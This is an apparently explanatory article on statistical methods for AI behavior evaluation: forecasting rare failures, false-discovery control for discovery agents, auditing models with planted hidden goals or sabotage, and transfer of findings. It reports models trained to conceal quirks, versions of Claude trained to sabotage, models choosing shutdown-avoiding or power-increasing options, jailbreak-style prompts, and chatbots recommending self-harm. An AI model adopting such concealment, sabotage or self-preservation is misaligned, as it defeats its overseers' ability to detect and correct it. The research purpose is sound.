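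Jones and colleagues rely on each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it will show the behavior. Two prompts may both look safe after one response each, even if their probabilities are 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. The danger comes mostly from the prompts with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability usually rises as the set of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues predict how fast it rises.

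1. They draw prompts at random and measure the elicitation probability p of each one.
2. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and work out what share of the prompts scored at least that high.
4. They fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment with n prompts, they set the share to 1/n and extend the line, which gives ψ = −(log n + b) ÷ a. They then convert this score back into a probability.

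(The paper prints the formula in the last step with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from its own equation for the line.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the top end approaches one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for the scores. −log p then shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a third.

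| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures, but the larger deployment would include a prompt that fails about once in 60 tries.

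The highest probability, which the paper calls the *worst-query risk*, is one of three forecasts. The *behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad response when the model responds once to each prompt:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The risk that at least one prompt triggers a rare behavior can be high even when each prompt looks safe on its own. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of triggering the behavior, the risk is about 63%.

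### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each. In most tests, the researchers measured the probability that Claude models would write one specific harmful sentence, or a key word within it. They could calculate this directly, without sampling thousands of responses. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

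When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test and deployment sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the baseline. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Most forecasts are therefore useful, but a minority are badly wrong, and a developer can't tell in advance which. Many of the errors concern tiny probabilities, where even a large factor may not change a decision.

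The direction of an error matters too, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a key word anywhere in the response. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

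In another test, without hostile users, they wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, increase its power or prevent a shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the small test had made the model favor that option. There, the average error was 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does when it has a real task.

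The largest deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but going from a thousand prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, twice as far on the logarithmic scale as anything they checked. The line is fit to only ten points, so its slope may be slightly off, and the resulting forecast error grows with the distance. An evaluator can estimate this uncertainty by repeating the fit on several random samples of prompts and comparing the forecasts.

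The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, so prompts from an investigator or from WeirdChat can't be used in the fit. A search selects them because they elicit the behavior, so their probabilities can't be used to estimate the highest probabilities in ordinary use. Recorded conversations from an earlier product or a small trial are a better source, although users may change what they ask, and attackers will adapt to the new model.

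Jones and colleagues see forecasting and searching as having opposite weaknesses. A search can find behavior too rare ever to occur in practice, and it can miss a common failure by exploring the wrong kind of prompt. A forecast covers the prompts people are expected to send, but only for a behavior that someone has already specified. To combine them, one can search first, write a rubric for each worrying behavior, and then measure its elicitation probability on a random sample of real prompts. Measuring small probabilities by plain sampling would take a lot of compute, so they suggest importance sampling and dropping prompts early when they are unlikely to be among the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities.

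## Measuring false discoveries and missed behaviors

A discovery tool can report behaviors that the target model doesn't have and miss behaviors that it does have. Even a long list of striking findings doesn't show how often either error occurs. Evaluators have to test each reported behavior on new data to find out how many are false, and they can count the missed behaviors only if they know which ones the tool could have found.

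Madras, Wang and colleagues warn in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) that a tool may infer a false pattern from a few real examples. For example, a few hand-picked pictures of orange cats are little evidence that an image generator draws orange cats more than 40% of the time when asked for cats in kitchens. Refining a rubric helps a judge label each picture correctly, but the pattern can still be false.

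### One hundred hypotheses and a 5% threshold

Researchers usually check a pattern with a statistical test that produces a *p-value*, the chance of seeing evidence at least this strong if the pattern isn't real. They commonly accept a pattern when its p-value is below 0.05. This works tolerably for a single hypothesis but badly for a hundred, because about five would pass by chance even if none were real.

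Suppose a tool proposes 100 differences between two models, and only 10 are real. Its significance test detects 8 of the 10, but also passes 5% of the 90 false ones by chance, or 4.5 on average. The tool reports about 12.5 differences, of which 36% are false, although each one passed a 5% test. If none of the 100 were real, the tool would still report five on average, and the chance of at least one false report would be 99.4%. Fixed cut-offs such as VibeCheck's have the same problem, because they don't get stricter as the number of candidates grows.

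The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of hypotheses, giving 0.0005 here. This keeps the chance of even one false report below 5%, but it rejects many real patterns. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, from 1995, controls the false discovery rate instead:

1. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate q, such as 5%.
2. Sort the p-values of all M hypotheses from smallest to largest.
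3. Give the p-value at rank i a limit of (i ÷ M) × q.
4. Find the last rank where the p-value is within its limit. Report that hypothesis and every one ranked before it.

Here are invented p-values for the 100 hypotheses.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0020 | No |
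| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.0090 | 0.0030 | No |
| 7 to 100 | higher | up to 0.05 | No |

The last rank within its limit is the fifth, so the procedure reports five hypotheses, including the fourth. Bonferroni would report two. To see why the limits rise, suppose that all 100 hypotheses were false. On average, 0.24 of them would have a p-value of 0.0024 or less by chance. That is 4.8% of the five reports, just under the chosen 5%.

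The false discovery rate is an average over many uses of the procedure. A particular list of five reports might contain no false ones, or one, which would be 20%.

### Side effects of changing a model

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, published in May 2026, applies this correction to a model before and after someone modifies it. The researchers group prompts by topic and have both versions answer the same ones. They divide the prompts in each group into one set for proposing hypotheses and another for testing them. All answers to a prompt go into the same set, because they can be nearly identical and splitting them would leak information between the sets.

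For each topic, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each version and describes how they differ. A cheaper judge then reads the description and one answer from the testing set, without knowing which version wrote it. The judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the description of the original model.

The *Mann–Whitney test* checks whether the original model's answers tend to score higher than the modified model's by comparing every answer from one with every answer from the other. Suppose the original's answers score 90, 70 and 60, and the modified model's score 65, 40 and 20. The original's answer scores higher in eight of the nine comparisons. This share, called the *AUC*, is 0.89 here and would average 0.5 for a useless description. But six answers are too few for this to be strong evidence. If the scores had nothing to do with the model, all 20 ways of dividing them into two groups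 of three would be equally likely, and 2 of them give an AUC this high, so the p-value is 0.10.

The researchers used 80 to 400 judgments per description, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at a 5% false discovery rate. The whole process cost about $0.09 per description. They studied three modifications using prompts from three sources: statements about personality and values (Persona), questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and the openings of Wikipedia sentences (BOLD). The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

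| Modification | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in Llama 3 8B | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning unsurprisingly stayed on topic better, but it also rejected harmful ideas and supported human oversight more often. The model with ten edited facts drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had trained it to answer "Tirana", Albania's capital, when asked where Abel Seyler lived when he died. It also seemed more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test based on yes-or-no answers to the Persona statements showed almost no change. The model made to forget Harry Potter was slightly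 more likely to leave sentences unfinished or complete them with errors.

The zero in the table is only partly reassuring. With 400 judgments per description, an AUC of about 0.60 would have passed even the strictest limit, so none of the 135 descriptions reached that AUC. A smaller difference, or one that GPT-5 failed to describe, could still exist. With only 80 judgments, passing the same limit would require an AUC of about 0.72.

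A description can also pass the test when only part of it is true. GPT-5 tends to bundle several differences into one description, and the judge may identify the model from only one of them. The broader themes, such as the greater willingness to justify harm, come from a summary of the validated descriptions, and the researchers didn't test each theme separately.

In an experiment with known differences, researchers instructed a Gemini model to answer as a particular persona, such as a believer in Hinduism, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They did this for 36 personas, each time using prompts about the other 35. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions of differences passed the statistical test, but only 65% named the persona. Most of the rest described related, vaguer traits. In every run, at least one description named the right persona, so someone reading the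 whole list would have had a good chance of identifying it.

### When the agent chooses its next probe

The prompts and the number of hypotheses in the side-effects pipeline are set in advance. Many newer tools use an *agent*, a language model that reads the results so far and chooses what to try next. Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often such tools are wrong.

Researchers gave discovery tools five questions to investigate, such as "When does a model write longer recipes in French than in English?" and "Which prompts make an image generator draw cats of a certain color disproportionately often?" The tools ranged from one that only asked the target model about itself to an agent that adapted its queries as it went and kept a research log. None ran statistical tests. The researchers then tried to replicate each reported behavior with 100 new queries.

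They estimated the number of false reports from the replications' p-values. False hypotheses have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them exceed 0.5. If 3 of 10 replications have p-values above 0.5, about 6 of the 10 reports are probably false. By this estimate, the tools' average false discovery rates ranged from roughly 40% to 80%, and on some tasks nearly every report was false. The questions were narrow and had countable answers, so these rates may not apply to open-ended searches. They are still a good reason to distrust an agent's own judgment of what it has found.

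One statistical problem with testing as the agent goes along is that repeated tests make false discoveries more likely. If an agent tests a false hypothesis on one batch of outputs after another and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it has a 23% chance of "confirming" the hypothesis within five batches.

An *e-value* avoids this problem. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the behavior is real. If the behavior isn't real, the gambler's expected money never exceeds $1, whenever the betting stops. A p-value converts to an e-value by the formula

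E = κp^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator picks beforehand. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. If a second batch gives 0.04, which converts to 2.5, the gambler has 5 × 2.5 = $12.50. A poor third batch with a p-value of 0.64 multiplies this by 0.625 and leaves $7.81.

A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, called *eBH*, sorts them from largest to smallest and sets a threshold of K ÷ (kα) at rank k, where K is the number of hypotheses and α is the acceptable false discovery rate. Like the original procedure, it finds the last rank that meets its threshold and reports every hypothesis up to that rank. Unlike the original's guarantee, eBH's holds however the hypotheses are related, which is useful when an agent tests many variations of one idea.

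The other problem is that K, the number of hypotheses tested, depends on the results. Suppose an agent gets evidence for a false hypothesis by chance, uses its remaining queries to pursue that hypothesis, and ends up testing 20 hypotheses instead of 100. At an α of 10%, the top hypothesis now needs an e-value of 200 instead of 1,000. The chance evidence has lowered the threshold that was supposed to guard against it, and the proof behind eBH no longer holds.

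A safe remedy is to set K in advance to the largest number of hypotheses that the query budget allows. Madras and colleagues tried this on the existing tools, using half of the queries for discovery and half for testing. False discovery rates fell to around the 10% target on average, though they stayed above it on some image tasks. The number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average.

Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of this loss by using the number of hypotheses actually tested. To make this safe, it limits what the agent can do and see. A hypothesis is closed to further testing once its e-value reaches 50 or it has gone through three rounds. When choosing what to test next, the agent sees only past hypotheses, the number of rounds each has had, and a rough category for the evidence, never the target's outputs. The agent's choices then depend on the evidence only through these categories,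 so the researchers can calculate how much the choices could inflate the error. The guarantee has the form

false discovery rate ≤ αε + δ

Here δ limits the chance that any false hypothesis reaches an e-value of 50, and ε is the expected e-value of a false hypothesis that doesn't. For typical settings and an α of 5%, the calculated limit ranges from 4.6% to 11%, and an evaluator can lower α to reach a chosen target. The experiments used a version that calculates the limit after the run. It guarantees the 10% target as long as no false hypothesis has reached 50, which should be true about 97% of the time.

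The next table gives averages per run. Some real but small effects fail to replicate in 100 queries, so the estimated share of false reports can be lower than the share that didn't replicate.

| Method | Text: reported | Text: replicated | Text: estimated false | Images: reported | Images: replicated | Images: estimated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a research log, no testing | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% | 8.1 | 3.5 | 53% |
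| The same agent with eBH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 10% |
| Adaptive testing with K set in advance | 4.7 | 4.4 | 1% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0% | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1% |
| Testing each hypothesis separately, no guarantee | 8.4 | 7.9 | 1% | 6.1 | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO found more real behaviors than the other methods with a guarantee, and hiding the outputs from the agent didn't hurt. A variant that let the agent see the outputs but used a stricter calculation found fewer behaviors on text and about the same number on images. The simpler method in the last row of the table did about as well in these tests, which is a reason not to give up too much for a guarantee. However, it exceeded the target false discovery rate in a separate simulation where real patterns were sparse.

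DISCO did worst at finding when a generator correctly mirrors a visual pattern. It found about one real behavior per run, while the untested agent found 2.25 among 7.5 reports. A team that can easily check every report might prefer the longer, less reliable list. The guarantee also requires that the target not change between queries and that the statistical tests be valid. It can't correct for a judge that misreads the outputs. Madras and colleagues also caution that a confirmed behavior may depend on how the agent wrote its test prompts.

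### Planting a behavior to see whether a tool finds it

Even a list with no false entries may cover only a small part of what a model does. Nobody has a complete list of any model's behaviors, so researchers measure missed behaviors by training a known one into a model and checking whether an auditor who hasn't been told what the behavior is can find it.

In July 2025 Anthropic tested three auditing agents in this way. One of them investigates a model by talking to it, searching its training data, and using tools that inspect its internal workings. Given a model with a hidden goal, this agent identified the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, but running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the same test while developing the agent, so these figures may somewhat overstate its ability. *AuditBench*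 (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three out of four human teams found the goal when they attempted the same task earlier.

The second agent writes tests for a behavior that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test could distinguish a model with the behavior from one without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. It found them by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read, so that person still had to do some of the work of rejecting false reports.

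AuditBench makes such tests much broader, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B made by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. The behaviors include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviors using two kinds of training data. *Transcripts* show the model exhibiting the behavior in conversation. *Synthetic documents* describe fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the behavior.

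They then trained the models not to admit to their behavior. Before this step, models trained on documents admitted to it on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts did so on about 9%, according to a project summary by Sheshadri and colleagues. One version of the secrecy training used only examples of good answers that didn't reveal the behavior. A stronger version, KTO, also penalized confessions and reduced both rates to about 1% or 2%.

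The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools and ends with ten guesses. These are its overall success rates with some of the tools.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plus raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Plus having the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
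| Plus choosing the first words of the target's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Plus summaries from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Plus changing the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the target to write outside its normal role or to continue from text it wouldn't have written. The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and runs them all. Without the helper, the same three tools did no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the auditor underused them. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the auditor never tried it.

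One planted behavior was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed it, since few auditors would think to say they worked at Anthropic. When the target wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked there. The auditor followed this up and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

Tools for reading a model's internals helped with some behaviors. On one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in one of 16 runs with ordinary conversation and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the tools that use a helper model, without reading the audited model's internals.

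The auditor could also miss a behavior when it had the evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy. When a tool fails, it therefore helps to check whether the behavior never appeared in the tool's output or the auditor failed to recognize it. The honesty tool led the auditor to pursue false leads because it made models report faults they didn't have.

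The way a behavior was trained into a model affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool did. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, and 22.2% for models trained on transcripts and given KTO. On the document-trained models, text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse. An evaluator who tested only on the easy models would have chosen tools that helped little, if at all, on the hard ones.

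AuditBench counts a run as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. It therefore measures missed behaviors but provides little information about false reports. Penalizing wrong guesses wouldn't fully solve this, because Llama already had quirks before the training, so a guess that doesn't match the planted behavior may still be true.

Including some models with no planted behavior gives a rough check on false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless versions. A researcher with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The result is encouraging about missed sabotage but gives little evidence about false alarms, because an auditor who wrongly accused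 half of all harmless models would still clear both of these a quarter of the time.

The agent's summary report and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two explicitly stated their intent to sabotage in conversations with the agent, which usually flagged these statements in its notes on individual transcripts. That evidence was lost when the agent summarized about 2,100 transcripts per model, because all five models often misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behavior, and other auditors can easily do the same.

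### Do planted behaviors resemble natural ones?

A planted behavior may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on a narrow task changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, while an unintended behavior may be more spread out. Some tools may also detect traces of how a behavior was planted. Text completion works best on models trained on documents about their own behavior, probably because the models reproduce those documents. A model that became sycophantic through ordinary training would have no such documents.

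Researchers have rarely checked how natural their model organisms (models with a planted behavior) are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares what earlier papers measured. Six of them, including well-known work on hidden objectives and on models with secret triggers, report how often the behavior appears. Only two of the six address whether the model's written reasoning or internal activity still looks natural, and both do so only partly. The 2026 paper also recommends that a model organism keep its general abilities, since a damaged model is a poor guide to how capable ones behave.

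However, measuring misses requires a known answer, and planting behaviors is the only one of these methods that provides one. AuditBench's models are also harder to audit in one respect, because their training penalizes confession, while a model with an accidental habit may admit to it freely. The saboteurs were trained on records of real work inside Anthropic, which makes the setting more realistic, though they weren't trained to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's agents have also found behaviors that nobody planted. The agent that searches for anything worrying found several in Claude 4, including a tendency for some conversations to drift into a state of "spiritual bliss".

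Those finds show that the agents work outside planted tests, but not what they missed in Claude 4. Failure on a planted behavior is therefore more informative than success. An auditor that can't find a behavior researchers deliberately made strong and consistent will probably struggle with a faint, accidental one, but an auditor that finds planted behaviors may still miss accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which way of planting behaviors best represents future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds. For the same reason, evaluators should report the success rate for each kind of training separately, since an average of 35% could include a rate of 20% on the models that matter most.

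## Testing whether a finding holds for other models and in real use

A finding can pass every statistical check and still describe only one model, on one set of prompts, at one time, so a team that uses a different model needs to know how far the finding extends. In the narrow sense, *transfer* means that a finding also holds for a model that was not used to discover it. Three related questions need separate tests.

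| Question | What changes in the test | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Does it hold for new prompts? | The prompts | The pattern isn't an accident of the first examples |
| Does it hold for another model? | The model | Both models have the weakness |
| Does it hold for a later version? | The version | The developer hasn't fixed it |
| Does it hold in real use? | The prompts, the users and the product around the model | People encounter it |

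Before testing a finding on another model, testers should test it with new prompts on the original model. Prompts that a search has selected usually show a weaker effect when retested, even on the same model. A tester who goes straight to another model can't tell whether a weaker effect there comes from this drop or from the finding not transferring.

### A transfer test in four steps

1. **Freeze the finding.** Write down the description, the test prompts, the judge and the scoring threshold before looking at any output from the new models.
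2. **Choose models by the suspected cause.** Include some that share it and some that lack it.
3. **Run a baseline on every model.** Use prompts of similar difficulty that don't contain the pattern.
4. **Report the rates for every model**, with the number of prompts and responses behind each.

Suppose a team suspects that a certain text encoder makes image generators confuse "few" and "many". The team writes 100 prompts that contain these words and 100 equally detailed prompts that don't, and gives both sets to three generators. These results are invented.

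| Generator | Has the suspected encoder? | Wrong pictures, "few" or "many" | Wrong pictures, baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, where the team found the failure | Yes | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| B | Yes | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| C | No | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

Generator C gets most prompts wrong whether or not they mention a quantity, and with 100 prompts of each kind, a difference of 10 points could easily be chance. Without the baseline, the failure would seem to have transferred to all three generators. The result supports the team's suspicion about the encoder but doesn't prove it, because A and B may have more in common than the encoder.

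### Did MultiMon's failures carry over to other encoders?

MultiMon routinely tests new prompts, which GPT-4 writes in pairs from each description. To test other models, Tong and colleagues used two image generators that don't rely on CLIP. DeepFloyd encodes prompts with T5, a language model trained on text, and DALL-E 3 has a proprietary encoder. The researchers gave both generators 27 prompts, such as "an empty glass" and "a birthday cake with 7 candles", and judged the pictures by hand. The failure rate was 70.8% on DeepFloyd and 69.3% on DALL-E 3.

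The prompts came from the figures in the first version of their paper, which appeared before DALL-E 3, so nobody could have chosen them to suit that model. However, they are probably harder than a random sample of MultiMon's output, because the researchers made the figures by running pairs of prompts through a generator and picking an output that was wrong.

Tong and colleagues report no baseline for these two generators. Their 20.5% baseline comes from Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and it counts pairs in which at least one picture is wrong, not single prompts. Some of the 27 prompts are also hard to judge. For example, it isn't obvious which pictures would fail to show "a slightly tall building".

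Neither rate corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 27 (19 would be 70.4%), so the researchers must have counted something other than one verdict per prompt, perhaps several pictures for each. The paper doesn't report how many. If we treat the result as about 19 failures in 27 independent prompts, the true rate could be from about 50% to 86%. The test shows that many of these prompts also fail on generators without CLIP, but not that 70% of CLIP's failures transfer.

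The researchers repeated the whole search with T5 in place of CLIP. GPT-4 described eight failures, and new pairs written from the descriptions collided 77.3% of the time on average. Several of the eight resemble CLIP's failures, including negation and confusion about who does what to whom. Tong and colleagues consider two specific to T5. It misses the difference in the number of people implied by pronouns such as "he" and "they", and differences in time of day, such as sunrise and midnight. In the paper's examples, prompts based on these two failures produced wrong pictures from DeepFloyd but not from Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP. The paper doesn't report rates for this contrast.

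The time-of-day failure also shows why a frozen finding needs more than a name. MultiMon's lists for CLIP and T5 both include "temporal differences", but for CLIP this means confusing an event that is happening with one that is about to happen, while for T5 it means confusing sunrise with midnight. Someone who compared only the names would report that the failure transfers between the two encoders, even though nobody had tested this.

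An evaluator with a new encoder should test it on the known failures and also search for new ones. Testing T5 only on CLIP's failures would have missed that T5 confuses sunrise with midnight.

### Shared parts or shared training data?

If two generators fail on the same prompt, they may share a faulty component, their components may have learned the same blind spot from similar data, or the prompt may be hard for any model. Tong and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the failures on DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3.

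Language models can make the same errors even when they have no known component in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two models that picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Two Llama models, one of which accepts images, agreed 97% of the time, which would be expected if one was built on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed 99.87% of the time, although the researchers know of no public statement linking the two.

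Models with shared characteristics agreed more often, but they tend to share both design and data, so this doesn't show which of the two explains the agreement. More accurate models also agreed more often. They may have learned the same things from the same data, or the questions they still get wrong may be misleading or have wrong official answers.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It suggests three causes: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and similar architectures. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters each picked every probability at random between 0 and 1, and half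 of the questions turned out to be yes, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75.

Models can share errors, so a second judge model, even one from another company, may accept the same wrong answer as the first. For factual questions, a check by a person or against a reliable source is more independent than a second model.

The most direct way to test a suspected component is to replace it. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its usual text encoder and with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP designed to handle negation. Accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The original encoder may still be at fault because, as Tong and colleagues warned, a generator trained on the old embeddings may not benefit from better ones. The benchmark also includes prompts without negation, where handling negation better wouldn't help.

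The encoder seems to matter for some failures, since the T5 search found patterns that the CLIP search didn't. But it probably doesn't explain all failures, because generators with different encoders fail on many of the same prompts. A cleaner experiment would be to train two generators on the same data with different encoders, and two more on different data with the same encoder.

### Which failures persist in current image generators?

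CLIP gave nearly the same embedding to both texts in every pair that MultiMon generated about negation. Two benchmarks from late 2026 show that much newer generators still have trouble with negation.

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tests text-to-image models with pairs of prompts such as "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp". Three vision models score how clearly the lamp appears in each picture, from 0 to 1, and the median becomes the picture's score. The *negation sensitivity index* is the first picture's score minus the second's. If the lamp scores 0.9 in the first picture and 0.1 in the second, the index is 0.8.

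The three open-weight generators (FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 and Stable Diffusion 3.5) scored at most 0.038. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09. On identical prompts, these two scored more than three times as high as the open-weight generators, but still very low. Even a perfect generator would score below 1, because objects averaged only about 0.64 even when the prompt asked for them.

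The index may make generators look worse than they are if the vision models have trouble recognizing the object in either picture, so the breakdown is more informative. In 8% to 19% of the pairs, depending on the generator, the forbidden object clearly appeared in both pictures. In another 9% to 25%, the generator only partly suppressed it. Most of the remaining pairs couldn't be classified because the object appeared too weakly in the first picture. Generators almost never reversed the instruction by drawing the lamp only when told not to. Nine people checked 420 of the pairs without knowing which generator had made them, and they also found that forbidden objects often persisted and that reversals were very rare.

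Elfatairy and colleagues tested negated attributes and spatial relations, such as "a non-red cup" and "the backpack is not above the parking meter". They required every named object to appear, so a generator couldn't pass by leaving out the cup. They compared each kind of negated prompt with positive prompts that had the same number of objects and statements, the kind of baseline the MultiMon transfer test lacked. Their automatic scoring agreed with the majority of three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

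Nine of the eleven setups tested did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement. For color, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%, even though the negated prompt should be easier. Any of the other nine colors on the benchmark's list would satisfy "a non-red cup", so a generator that picked colors at random would get about 90% of such cups right. Naming a color evidently makes the generator more likely to use it, even after "non-". Across all categories, for 41.5% of the failed statements, the image showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden.

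Spatial relations also remain difficult, with or without negation. When a prompt said that one object was near another or far from it, the generators got it right 45.8% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the negated versions. Some of these failures come from missing or extra objects rather than wrong distances. On the most complex prompts, no generator was right more than 8.4% of the time.

The evidence on counting is older. Gautam and colleagues describe an earlier test of DALL-E 3 and another type of generator on relations, negation and numbers. Negation failed most often, and no generator's pictures got more than 50% agreement from human raters. Neither of the two new benchmarks is designed to test whether a generator draws seven candles when asked for seven. They also don't cover most of MultiMon's other patterns, such as "few" and "many" or light and heavy rain, so we can't assume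 that these failures persist or that developers have fixed them.

### Do prompts and traits transfer between chatbots?

Li and colleagues trained investigator models to write prompts that get Llama-3.1 8B to produce responses that safety training is supposed to prevent, then tested those prompts on other language models. The success rate stayed high on a larger Llama model but fell to 28% or less on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though each result counts the best of 25 attempts.

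Some of this transfer may have come from the investigators' training data. The investigators had first learned from real conversations between people and chatbots. When Li and colleagues used synthetic conversations instead, the investigators rarely succeeded on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but still had high success rates on the Llama models. The researchers had worried that the real conversations might include people's attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. If so, part of the transfer reflected what those people knew about chatbots, rather than a weakness that the investigator had discovered in Llama and that other models shared.

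An open model is a reasonable stand-in for a larger model of the same family, but a poor one for another company's product. If prompts found on one model fail on another, that doesn't prove the second model is safe, because an investigator trained against it might find different prompts that work.

No one has tested VibeCheck's findings in a comparable way. Each of its lists describes one comparison on one set of prompts. Llama-3-70B seemed friendly compared with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but it might seem formal compared with some other chatbot. To find out whether a trait holds more widely, a team could keep the axes fixed and have the same judges apply them to new prompts and new pairs of models. This would take less computation than a full run because it skips the step of proposing axes.

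### What varies by model and version

Chowdhury and colleagues catalog strange responses from six open-weight models in WeirdChat, and they attribute each highlighted example to a single model. Inkling made an unwanted sexual suggestion to a user who asked how to clean kitchen tiles. Nemotron 3 Ultra recommended self-harm to a user who wanted a symbolic way to seal a promise with a friend. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user with large medical bills that suicide would help his family, then listed crisis services in the same reply.

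The catalog doesn't show whether these behaviors are unique to those models. The researchers estimated each behavior's rate on the model being searched, and they don't publish a comparison across all six. A model with many entries on one subject may be worse than the others, or the search may have worked better on it. Since the prompts are public, anyone can run them on the other five models. The two Qwen3.6 models would be a good place to start, because they share a developer and generation but differ in size.

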